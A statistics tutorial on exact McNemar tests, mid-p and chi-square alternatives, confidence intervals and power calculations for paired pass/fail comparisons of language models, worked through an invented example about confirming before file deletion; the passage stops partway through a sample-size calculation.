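# Exact binomial tests and power for paired evaluation of language-model behaviour across prompts and interfaces

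## Paired pass/fail evaluation and the terms it uses

Paired pass/fail evaluation compares two language models, or two versions of one model, on a behaviour that a response either shows or lacks. An evaluator sends the same prompts to both models. A grader, which may be a person, a script or another model, marks each response pass or fail, and the analysis then checks whether the two marks for each prompt agree. The usual statistical test for such data is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Medical researchers also use it for matched patients and before-and-after measurements. Its exact version uses the probabilities of fair coin tosses, so it suits evaluations of a few dozen prompts, where large-sample approximations are least reliable.

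### An invented example

Suppose a company is thinking of replacing its current model, the baseline A, with a candidate, B. Both can delete files on a user's behalf, and the company wants to know whether each model asks for confirmation before deleting anything. Its staff write 60 prompts, each a scenario in which the user's request leads to a deletion, and send all 60 to both models through the plain API (the interface software uses to send text to a model and get text back). A response passes if the model asks first. Statisticians call A and B the two arms of the comparison, a term from clinical trials.

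| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 46 | 9 | 55 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 48 | 12 | 60 |

A passes 55 of the 60 prompts (91.7%) and B passes 48 (80%). Published pass rates give only these totals, but the test requires the four cell counts that make them up.

A did better on these 60 prompts, and no test is needed to show that. But the company cares about deletion requests in general, and another 60 scenarios would have produced a somewhat different table. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a large, unseen "super-population" of questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, makes the same assumption and points out that without it the gap is a fixed quantity with nothing left to test. The assumption is convenient but often generous, since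 nobody drew the company's 60 scenarios at random from a list of all deletion requests. Models also vary their answers from run to run, so the chance variation in the table comes from the responses as well as the choice of prompts.

### Coin tosses and the vocabulary of testing

The binomial distribution can show how easily luck could produce a 9-to-2 split. It gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries, all with the same chance of success. For a fair coin, these probabilities can be found by counting sequences of tosses. Twelve tosses have 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely sequences. One of these has no heads, 12 have one head, 66 have two and 220 have three. The probability of three heads or fewer is therefore 299/4,096, or 0.073. OnlineStatBook's *Binomial Distribution* also works through this sum.

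Suppose someone suspects a coin is biased, tosses it 12 times and gets three heads. The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the coin is fair. The **p-value** is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed. A **one-sided test** counts only results in one direction, so if the suspicion was always that the coin gives too few heads, the p-value is the probability of three heads or fewer, which is 0.073. A **two-sided test** also counts the equally lopsided results of nine heads or more, which doubles the p-value to 0.146. The company in the example should use a two-sided test unless it decided beforehand that only one direction mattered, because B could turn out better or worse than A.

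The **significance level** is the p-value cut-off below which the tester rejects the null hypothesis, usually 0.05 by convention. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the cut-off is part of the design and should be set before the data are collected, while the p-value is computed from the data. With 12 tosses and a two-sided cut-off of 0.05, the tester rejects fairness on seeing 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 or 12 heads. A fair coin gives one of these counts 3.9% of the time.

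**Power** is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular real effect exists, so it can be calculated only for a stated effect. If the coin actually lands heads 80% of the time, a test on 12 tosses rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.56. If it lands heads 60% of the time, that probability is under 0.09.

Greenland and colleagues list 25 common misreadings of these terms, two of which cause most of the problems in small evaluations. The first is to read a p-value of 0.146 as a 14.6% chance that the coin is fair, when the calculation assumes a fair coin from the start. The second is to conclude that the coin is fair because the p-value is above the cut-off. Three heads in 12, which gives a p-value of 0.146, is also the most likely result from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Greenland and colleagues add that the p-value depends on every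 assumption behind the calculation, including that nobody chose the analysis after seeing which one gave a small p-value.

The company's null hypothesis is that the two arms have the same underlying pass rate (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*). A's pass rate is the chance that both arms pass plus the chance that only A passes. B's is the chance that both pass plus the chance that only B passes. Both rates include the chance that both pass, so they are equal exactly when "only A passes" and "only B passes" are equally likely. A prompt that one arm passes and the other fails is a **discordant pair**. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. The company has 11 discordant pairs, nine of them in A's favour, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.065.

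### Why both arms get the same prompts

Scenarios differ in difficulty. Almost any model will probably ask before wiping an entire project folder, whereas many will miss a deletion buried in the fourth step of a tidying-up job. If A and B each got their own 60 prompts, one of them might have received the easier set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this with two students who sit different years' exams. A score of 60% against 50% could reflect an easier paper, and the gap is better evidence if both sat the same one. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05, and a paired one needs about 8.

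Miller gives the algebra. Write s_A and s_B for the two arms' scores on a prompt (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and n for the number of prompts. The variance of the measured gap is then

(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n

where the covariance, the last term, is positive if the arms tend to pass and fail the same prompts. An unpaired design has no such term to subtract. The benefit therefore depends on the two models having some agreement about which prompts are hard. Miller expects this even of unrelated models, and so calls the reduction "free".

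The bottom corner of the invented table shows the shared difficulty. A fails 5 prompts, B fails 12, and 3 of these failures are on the same prompts. If the failures were independent, the arms would share about one on average (5 × 12 / 60), and about 15 prompts would be discordant instead of 11. The formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the gap) of 5.3 percentage points, against 6.3 without the covariance term. To match the smaller error with separate prompts for each arm, the company would need about 1.4 times as many prompts per arm.

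That gain is modest compared with those seen in real data. Kotawala compared required sample sizes for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, and the paired test needed fewer prompts in every case, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). However, pairing requires the result for every prompt from both arms, which a published average does not include.

### The 49 prompts on which the arms agree

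Of the 60 prompts, both arms pass 46 and both fail three. Swapping the labels A and B leaves these 49 results unchanged, so they can't favour either arm, and removing them doesn't change A's lead of seven. They also don't weaken the evidence from the other 11 prompts, where A alone passes nine and B alone passes two.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare a Yiddish language model with a Llama model, excludes the agreeing pairs as uninformative. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which also uses the test, states that they "carry no information about a difference". *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives a made-up example of 44 pairs of twins, with one twin in each pair receiving a treatment. Only the treated twin passes in nine pairs, and only the untreated twin passes in two. The other 33 pairs agree,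 compared with 49 in the company's data, but the exact p-value is 0.065 in both.

The agreeing prompts do affect the size of the difference. A split of nine against two is a difference of 15.9 percentage points among Fay's 44 pairs and 11.7 among the company's 60 prompts. Fagerland and colleagues describe a less common exact test that uses the total number of pairs, but even there the agreeing pairs enter only as a count and favour neither side.

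### Gap, discordance rate and share

Readers easily run together three quantities that come out of the same table.

- The **gap** is the difference between the pass rates: (9 − 2) / 60 = 11.7 percentage points. It measures how much more often, over all prompts, one arm does the right thing.
- The **discordance rate** is the proportion of prompts on which the arms differ at all: (9 + 2) / 60 = 18.3%. It has no direction.
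- The **share** is the proportion of discordant pairs that favour one arm: 9 / 11 = 81.8% for A. It has a direction, but gives no idea how often the arms differ.

The gap equals the discordance rate times (2 × share − 1), so any two of these quantities determine the third. Here the gap is 0.183 × 0.636 = 0.117. Someone who hears that "the models differ on 18% of prompts" and concludes that B is 18 points worse has mistaken the discordance rate for the gap. The 82% share can lead to a worse mistake, because it is easily read as a pass rate.

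Other comparisons show how freely the three can vary. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a hypothetical set of 20 problems, on which a repair method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one right one. Its net lead is seven, the same as A's, but on a third as many problems. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports real data from running Anthropic's models on the same 20 flawed items under two prompting conditions, which serve as the arms. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 15 items under the first condition and 18 under the second, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 18 to 17.

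| Comparison | Pairs | Discordant split | Gap (points) | Discordance rate | Share for the leading arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B (invented) | 60 | 9 to 2 | 11.7 | 18% | 82% |
| Fay's twins (invented) | 44 | 9 to 2 | 15.9 | 25% | 82% |
| Specification repair (invented) | 20 | 8 to 1 | 35 | 45% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, two conditions | 20 | 4 to 1 | 15 | 25% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, two conditions | 20 | 3 to 2 | 5 | 25% | 60% |

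The two Claude models have the same discordance rate, but one has a gap three times as large as the other's. Fable 5.1's share is nearly the same as A's, but it is based on only five discordant pairs, compared with 11 for A, and its p-value is 0.38.

Pass rates alone don't determine how the discordant pairs split. If A passes 55 of 60 and B passes 48, the split could be 7 to 0 (if B also fails everything that A fails), 12 to 5 (if they share no failures) or anything in between. The exact p-value would be 0.016 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Readers therefore need the discordant counts as well as the pass rates to compute the p-value.

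### Interface variants and the three design numbers

An **interface variant** is one way of delivering the same prompt to the model. The company has four: the plain API; the API with a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the operator that the model receives before the user's message; a chat application; and a tool-using agent, in which surrounding software lets the model run commands and act on the results. The request to delete a file is identical in all four, but its context differs. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that chat applications add hidden system prompts that a default API request lacks, and they measured accuracy 3.4 points higher on average through the API than through chat applications. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the related point that an evaluation of an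 agent always measures the model together with the software around it.

Before collecting any data, the evaluator has to choose how many prompts to write, how many interface variants to send each one through, and how many times to repeat each run. Repeats are needed because a model may ask for confirmation on one attempt and skip it on the next. The total number of responses is the product of these three numbers, doubled for the two arms. Sixty prompts sent through four variants once each produce 480 responses. Running everything three times produces 1,440, but these still cover only 60 scenarios.

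## Running the exact test on paired results

The exact test needs only both arms' pass or fail marks on the same prompts, sent through a single interface variant. Here, those are the marks for the company's 60 plain-API prompts.

### The 9-to-2 split worked in full

1. **Count the discordant pairs.** Only A passes nine prompts, and only B passes two. Textbooks usually call these counts b and c. Together they make 11 discordant pairs.
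2. **Sum the binomial tail.** Eleven tosses of a fair coin have 2^11 = 2,048 equally likely sequences. One has no heads, 11 have one head and 55 have two. The probability of two heads or fewer is 67/2,048 = 0.033, which is the one-sided p-value.
3. **Double it.** A 9-to-2 split in B's favour would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is 134/2,048 = 0.065.

As a formula, with m for the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) for the number of ways in which exactly k of n tosses can land heads:

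p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, m)] / 2^(b+c)

If b and c are equal, the doubled sum exceeds 1, so the p-value is capped at 1. *MameLoshnLM* has such a case, a 14-to-14 split between two models on forms of the Yiddish verb "to have".

Statistical software offers several rules for a two-sided binomial p-value. One doubles the smaller tail, and another adds up the probabilities of every outcome that is no more likely than the one observed. Fay proves that these rules always give the same p-value for the exact McNemar's test, because the binomial distribution for a fair coin is symmetric.

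A software function for paired results may not run the exact test. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest` runs it when given one of the discordant counts, the total number of discordant pairs and a probability of 0.5 (here 9, 11 and 0.5), as in *MameLoshnLM*. In R, `mcnemar.test` uses a large-sample approximation instead, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, and applies a continuity correction unless the user turns it off.

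### How lopsided a split has to be

At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the company can't reject the null hypothesis. If a single prompt had gone the other way, the split would have been 10 to 1, with a p-value of 0.012, and the company could have rejected it. For each number of discordant pairs, the table shows the most even split that reaches 0.05, followed by the split one pair closer to even, which doesn't. The last column gives the mid-p value, which is an alternative to the exact p-value and is explained in the next part.

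| Discordant pairs | Least lopsided split that reaches 0.05 | Exact p | Next split towards even | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | 5–0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 5–1 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 7–0 | 0.016 | 6–1 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 | 7–1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 7–2 | 0.180 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 | 8–2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 11 | 10–1 | 0.012 | 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
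| 12 | 10–2 | 0.039 | 9–3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 | 11–4 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | 14–6 | 0.115 | 0.078 |

Five discordant pairs cannot give a significant result. Even if all five favour the same arm, the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, the probability that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way, which is above the 0.05 cut-off. One arm must therefore lead by at least six prompts, however many prompts the evaluation has. That is a gap of 10 percentage points on 60 prompts and 30 percentage points on 20 prompts.

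The table also shows the test's false-alarm rate, which is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when the arms are equally good. With 11 discordant pairs, the exact test rejects only at 10–1 or 11–0 in either direction, and a fair coin produces one of these splits 1.2% of the time. The evaluator was prepared to accept 5%, but also rejecting at the next possible split, 9–2, would raise the rate to 6.5%. Statisticians call a test conservative if its real false-alarm rate is below the chosen level. A conservative test also misses more real differences.

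### Three other tests on the same counts

| Test | Calculation for 9 to 2 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 134 / 2,048 | 0.065 |
| Mid-p | (134 − 55) / 2,048 | 0.039 |
| Chi-square, no correction | (9 − 2)² / 11 = 4.45 | 0.035 |
| Chi-square, continuity correction | (9 − 2 − 1)² / 11 = 3.27 | 0.070 |

The **mid-p** test uses the same binomial distribution but counts only half the probability of the observed result. The 9–2 split accounts for 55 of the 67 sequences in the tail, so halving its share lowers the p-value considerably. This offsets the conservatism that comes from whole-number counts.

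The **chi-square** version, McNemar's original test, replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. A fair coin gives 5.5 heads in 11 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of 1.66. Nine heads is 2.11 standard deviations above that average, and 3.5% of a normal curve's area lies at least that far from the centre in either direction. The 4.45 in the table is the square of 2.11.

The **continuity correction**, which Edwards proposed in 1948, adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. It treats a count of nine as covering everything from 8.5 to 9.5 and measures from 8.5, the edge nearer the average. That edge is 1.81 standard deviations from the average, which gives a p-value of 0.070. The correction is meant to match the exact test closely, and here it does.

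The uncorrected chi-square test is very inaccurate when there are very few discordant pairs. For a 4-to-0 split it gives a p-value of 0.046, while the exact two-sided p-value is 0.125, the probability that four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends the exact test when b and c are small, and reports that the corrected chi-square p-value nearly matches the exact one once both counts exceed 50.

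All of these versions are in current use. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the uncorrected chi-square to compare 17 models' passes and fails on the same prompts in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* uses the corrected chi-square. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact test to check whether rewording a question changes how well an email assistant answers it. Indirect wordings lowered the main model's accuracy by 3.2 points (p = 0.007). A difference that clear would be significant under any of the four tests, but a 9-to-2 split would be significant under the test used in the Chinese–English study and not under those used in the other two.

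The company therefore has to specify its test, the cut-off, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided before it sees any responses. Running all four tests and reporting only the smallest p-value amounts to using the most lenient test without disclosing it. The company must also make this choice for each interface variant, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### The dispute over the exact test

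Fagerland and colleagues argue against ever using the exact test, though textbooks traditionally recommend it for small samples and the chi-square test for large ones. They compared the four tests above with a fifth, the exact unconditional test. For each test, they added up the probabilities of all the possible tables on which it would reject, rather than simulating random data.

The false-alarm calculations covered 9,595 scenarios in which the two pass rates were equal, all tested at the 5% level. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 pass rates from 0% to 100%, and five levels of agreement between the two outcomes in a pair. Separate calculations gave the number of pairs each test needs for 80% power.

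| Test | Average false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs for 80% power at a 25-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | none | 49 |
| Chi-square, corrected | 1.90% | 3.57% | none | 50 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% | 42 |

The sample sizes in the last column are averages over 15 combinations of pass rate and agreement. They are useful for comparing the tests, but Fagerland and colleagues warn against using them to plan a study. The average false-alarm rates give a lot of weight to pass rates near 0% and 100%, which Fagerland and colleagues think makes the tests look more conservative than they would be in a typical study. This concern applies less to safety evaluations, where pass rates above 90% are common.

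In two medical studies, the exact and mid-p tests fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. One study tested 21 children for a lung problem before and after a transplant, and the discordant pairs split 7 to 1. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The other had 161 cancer patients and a 16-to-6 split, which gives an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. The tests disagree despite the larger sample because only 22 of those patients changed status.

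Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test or the exact unconditional test in any situation, and the uncorrected chi-square test if small but frequent breaches of the 5% level are acceptable. Similarly, *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) quotes the statisticians Agresti and Gottard, who think it more sensible to choose a method whose real error rate is close to the stated one. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to report the performance of clinical AI models, describes the mid-p test as often preferred in small to moderate samples.

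The main reason to use the exact test is that its false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%, whatever the pass rates, the agreement between arms or the number of prompts. Nobody has proved this for the mid-p test. Its false-alarm rate stayed within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios checked, which is good evidence for samples of 10 to 100 pairs, but those scenarios don't cover every possible case.

That record is also an average over evaluations with different numbers of discordant pairs. With exactly 11, the mid-p test rejects at 9–2, and a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided 6.5% of the time. With eight, the false-positive rate is 7.0%. The average stays under 5% because at other counts, such as seven or ten, the mid-p test rejects only when the exact test does. An evaluator who already has 11 discordant pairs may care more about the 6.5% rate than about the average.

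*An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025), which covers separate groups rather than pairs, notes that tests that aren't exact often have more power because they give up the guarantee on the false-positive rate. It also notes that how much extra error to tolerate is subjective.

The exact unconditional test complicates this defence, because it also has the guarantee and needs about as few pairs as the mid-p test. It covers every table that 60 prompts could produce, including those with more or fewer than 11 discordant pairs. The p-value is the highest probability, across all possible discordance rates, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. However, nobody can check the result by hand, and when Fagerland and colleagues wrote, only one commercial package, StatXact, could run the test.

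The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. If the company raises a false alarm, it keeps A when B would have been just as careful. If it misses a real difference, it releases a model that deletes files without asking. A conservative test makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, which is wrong for a safety check. But if a developer wants to announce that its new model is safer than the old one, outsiders will worry that the improvement isn't real, so the conservative test's guarantee is worth having.

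The guarantee also doesn't require much more data. Going from 43 pairs to 49 is a 14% increase, which for the company would mean eight or nine more scenarios. An evaluator who can write more prompts should do that and use the exact test. One who can't has a reasonable case for the mid-p test, if the plan specified it. Either way, publishing the two discordant counts lets readers run whichever test they trust.

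### A split verdict on 10,042 questions

The tests can also disagree in very large samples. Kotawala compared two open-weight models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage. Of the 10,042 questions, Gemma alone answered 295 correctly and Llama alone answered 249 correctly, so Gemma led by 46 questions, or 0.46 percentage points.

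The uncorrected chi-square and mid-p tests both give p = 0.049, while the exact test gives p = 0.054. Kotawala also used a paired bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times and recalculates the gap each time. Its 95% interval for the gap includes zero. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level under the first two methods but not under the exact test or the bootstrap. In the other six close comparisons from the same leaderboard data, the difference was not significant under any of the four methods.

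Whether a method's p-value falls above or below 0.05 means little here, because 0.049 and 0.054 are practically the same evidence. The company's four p-values range from 0.035 to 0.070 because a normal curve approximates 11 coin tosses much less accurately than 544. Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts also suggest that the choice of test matters less in larger samples. All the tests had false-alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%, and the exact test's median power was 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the mid-p test.

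### When a one-sided test is legitimate

The company's one-sided p-value is 0.033, so a one-sided test at 0.05 would find B significantly worse. This test is legitimate only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing any results and would make the same decision for a difference in the other direction, however large, as for no difference.

The company could meet both conditions. If it only needs to decide whether to block B for being less careful than A, it will release B whether B is equally careful or more careful. But if it would also advertise a strong result in B's favour, it is interested in both directions and needs a two-sided test.

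Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing that A is ahead amounts to running a two-sided test with a cut-off of 0.10, which can double the false-alarm rate. A common safeguard is to hold one-sided tests to a cut-off of 0.025. For differences in the chosen direction, this always gives the same verdict as a two-sided test at 0.05. The company's p-value of 0.033 does not meet the 0.025 cut-off.

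### A confidence interval for the gap

A p-value doesn't show how much worse B might be. For that the company needs a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true gap in about 95% of repeated studies. The simplest kind, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* gives the variance of the gap as

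(discordance rate − gap²) / n

For the company, the variance of the estimated difference is (0.183 − 0.0136) / 60, so the standard error is 5.3 points. The 95% interval is 11.7 ± 10.4 points, or 1.2 to 22.1 points.

The Wald interval is poor in small samples, and if there are no discordant pairs it shrinks to a single point at zero. Bonett and Price's adjustment adds one imaginary pair to each of the two discordant counts, which gives an interval of 0.2 to 22.3 points for the company.

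Tango's 1998 score interval is more careful. It tests every possible value for the true gap and keeps those not rejected at the 5% level. For each value, it subtracts the lead expected under that gap from A's observed lead of seven prompts, then divides the difference by the standard error that the gap implies. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the formula, which produces an interval of 1.0 to 23.5 points for the company. For a gap of zero, the calculation is the same as the uncorrected chi-square test, so Tango's interval excludes zero whenever that test rejects.

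The exact test has a matching interval, but for the share instead of the gap. Fay calculates it for his 9-to-2 example as a range of odds, which converts to a share of between 48% and 98% for the leading arm. That range includes 50%, in line with the exact p-value of 0.065. Converting it with the company's discordance rate of 18.3% gives a gap of between −0.7 and 17.5 points. The upper limit is too low because this conversion treats the discordance rate as known, when the company has only estimated it from 60 prompts. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) compares several intervals for the paired gap, including an exact one that the R package ExactCIdiff calculates without assuming the rate is known.

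The company would do best to report Tango's interval next to the exact p-value, and to explain that the interval excludes zero because it matches a less conservative test. For the company's decision, the interval's width matters more than whether it just includes or just excludes zero, because B could be anywhere from barely worse than A to more than 20 points worse.

An interval is just as useful when the p-value is high. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports an interval beside every p-value. For Claude Fable 5.1's 15-point gap on 20 items, the interval runs from −7 to 37 points. Claude Opus 5.5 did not wrongly flag any of 20 sound items under either prompting condition, so there were no discordant pairs and the p-value is 1. The interval still runs from −16 to +16 points, so the result falls well short of showing that the two conditions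 are equivalent.

### What "exact" doesn't cover

The test is exact only in how it calculates the p-value, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. The calculation assumes that if the arms are equally good, the discordant pairs behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. An evaluation can violate that assumption in ways that choosing a different test won't fix.

The prompts may favour one arm. Suppose the company's staff had taken their scenarios from complaints that A deleted a file without asking. A would probably fail many of these again, so B would look better even if the two models were equally careful on deletion requests overall. Prompts that the developers used to tune A would bias the comparison towards A. Adding more prompts from the same source would make the p-value smaller without removing the bias. Grading can cause a similar bias. A script that searches responses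 for "are you sure" will fail a model that asks for confirmation in different words.

The prompts may also be related. If several of the nine prompts that only A passes are rewordings of one scenario, they are closer to one independent observation than to several. *PriorProof* (2026), which compares a measure of mathematical proofs' novelty with language models' judgements, merged 12 sets of triplicate items before running the exact test, then found a split of 8 to 15 and a p-value of 0.21. *MameLoshnLM* runs the test on individual words from 929 sentences, so many of its pairs share a sentence. Some of its p-values are below 10^−29, but they are exact only if a model's success on one word is independent of its success on the others.

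## Computing exact power and the number of prompts needed

The company's first evaluation was largely inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.065 and an interval from about 1 point to more than 20. Suppose it plans a second evaluation with new scenarios. It wants to know how likely the exact test is to reject the null hypothesis if B is less careful than A, and how many prompts would raise that probability to 80%, the conventional target.

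Power, like the p-value, depends on how often only A passes a prompt and how often only B does, not just on the two pass rates. The company assumes that only A passes 15% of prompts and only B passes 3%. If both arms pass another 77%, the pass rates are 92% for A and 80% for B, a gap of 12 points, with a discordance rate of 18%. These assumptions are close to the first evaluation's results, but its 11 discordant pairs are too few to estimate either probability precisely.

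### The exact calculation

In a paired evaluation, both the number of discordant pairs and their split between the arms vary from one set of prompts to another. The exact test takes the number of discordant pairs as given, so the calculation first finds the power for each possible number, then averages these values, weighted by the probability of each number. *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, presents the calculation this way.

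**Step 1: power for a given number of discordant pairs.** Call this number d. The critical split for d pairs fixes the largest number of exceptions, m, that still allows a rejection. With 9 pairs, m is 1, because 8–1 reaches the 0.05 cut-off and 7–2 doesn't. Under the company's assumptions, each discordant pair favours A with probability 0.15 / 0.18 = 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. With 9 pairs, the test rejects if the split is 9–0 or 8–1:

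(5/6)^9 + 9 × (1/6) × (5/6)^8 = 0.194 + 0.349 = 0.543

A full calculation adds the chance that B wins by a significant margin, which is negligible here.

**Step 2: the average over d.** Each prompt is discordant with probability 0.18, so the number of discordant pairs among n prompts follows a binomial distribution. Weighting each answer from step 1 by the probability of that d gives

power = Σ C(n, d) × D^d × (1 − D)^(n − d) × R(d)

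where the sum runs from d = 0 to n, D is the discordance rate and R(d) is the rejection probability from step 1. With 5 or fewer discordant pairs, R(d) is zero. In pseudocode, with `a` for the chance that only A passes and `b` for the chance that only B passes:

```
function exact_power(n, a, b):
    power = 0
    for d from 6 to n:
        weight = binomial_pmf(d, n, a + b)
        m = largest k with 2 * binomial_cdf(k, d, 0.5) <= 0.05
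        reject = binomial_cdf(m, d, b / (a + b))
               + binomial_cdf(m, d, a / (a + b))
        power = power + weight * reject
    return power
```

For 60 prompts the expected number of discordant pairs is 60 × 0.18 = 10.8. The table gives the rows that contribute most to the sum.

| Discordant pairs | Probability of this number | Critical split | Probability of rejecting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
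| 5 or fewer | 0.030 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.093 | 8–0 | 0.233 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.118 | 8–1 | 0.543 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 9–1 | 0.485 | 0.064 |
| 11 | 0.132 | 10–1 | 0.431 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.118 | 10–2 | 0.677 | 0.080 |
| 13 | 0.096 | 11–2 | 0.628 | 0.060 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 12–2 | 0.579 | 0.041 |
| 15 | 0.047 | 12–3 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| All values | 1 | | | 0.504 |

The power is 0.50, so if B skips confirmation on 12 more prompts in every 100 than A does, a 60-prompt evaluation has an even chance of detecting the difference. Skipping step 2 and using the expected number of discordant pairs, rounded to 11, would have given 0.43, and using 12 would have given 0.68. Neither is the power of the planned evaluation, because the company can't choose how many discordant pairs it gets. It has a 22% chance of getting 8 or fewer, and then its chance of a significant result is at most a third.

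The same weighted average, with a fair coin in place of the 5-to-1 odds, gives the test's actual false-alarm rate, which SAS reports as "Actual Alpha". For 60 prompts and a discordance rate of 18%, it is 2.3%, less than half of the 5% allowed. The mid-p test has a false-alarm rate closer to 5%, and its power at 5-to-1 odds, with the same number of prompts and discordance rate, is 0.61.

### Why an extra discordant pair can lower the power

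The values in the fourth column of the table rise unevenly, in a pattern statisticians call a sawtooth. They drop from 0.54 at 9 pairs to 0.43 at 11, jump to 0.68 at 12, drop to 0.58 at 14 and jump again at 15.

Power can fall as pairs are added because the number of permitted exceptions is a whole number. With 9, 10 or 11 pairs, the test allows one exception. Within that range, each extra pair gives B another chance to win a prompt, so a second exception becomes more likely and the power falls. At 12 pairs the test allows two exceptions, and the power jumps. The false-alarm rate follows the same pattern, falling from 3.9% at 9 pairs to 1.2% at 11 and returning to 3.9% at 12.

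SAS illustrates the sawtooth with an airline that wants to show that a new schedule has cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%, using a one-sided exact test on a fixed number of flights. The power is 0.804 with 119 flights, falls to 0.762 with 122, and stays above 0.80 only from 130 flights onwards. An analyst who picked the first sample size to reach the 0.80 target would choose 119, and observing one more flight would bring the power below the target. The jumps occur at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate of late arrivals, so an analyst can pick a peak without knowing that rate.

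In a paired evaluation, the sawtooth in exact power is less of a problem because the company chooses the number of prompts, and averaging over d, the number of discordant pairs, smooths the power curve. Under the company's assumptions, exact power at around 100 prompts rises by about half a percentage point per added prompt, with no dips. The sawtooth matters again if almost every prompt is discordant, or if the evaluator plans to keep running prompts until it has a set number of discordant pairs. With 5-to-1 odds, an evaluator following that plan needs 17 discordant pairs for 80% power, and every larger number also meets the target.

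A safe way to choose n is to compute the exact power for every n across a range and take the smallest n from which the power stays at or above the target. The evaluator should then repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions, since these usually matter far more than the sawtooth. In the airline example, 119 flights give a power of 0.92 if the true late rate is 18% and 0.62 if it is 22%. The company's plan is just as sensitive. If A alone passes 15% of prompts, the standard formula given below requires 62 prompts when B alone passes 1%, 96 when B alone passes 3% and 155 when B alone passes 5%. B alone passed 2 of the first 60 prompts, which is compatible with all three rates.

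### Connor's formula

Before computers made the exact sum easy, planners used a normal approximation. The most common version comes from a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. With D for the discordance rate and g for the gap, the number of prompts is

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²)]² / g²

The 1.96 is the two-sided 5% cut-off on a normal curve, and 0.84 is the point that 80% of the curve lies below. The two square roots are standard deviations of the difference between the arms' scores on one prompt. The first applies if the arms are equally good and determines where the cut-off falls, while the second applies if the gap is real and determines how far results scatter around it.

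For the company:

1. √0.18 = 0.424, and 1.96 × 0.424 = 0.832.
2. √(0.18 − 0.0144) = 0.407, and 0.84 × 0.407 = 0.342.
3. (0.832 + 0.342) / 0.12 = 9.78, which squares to 95.7.

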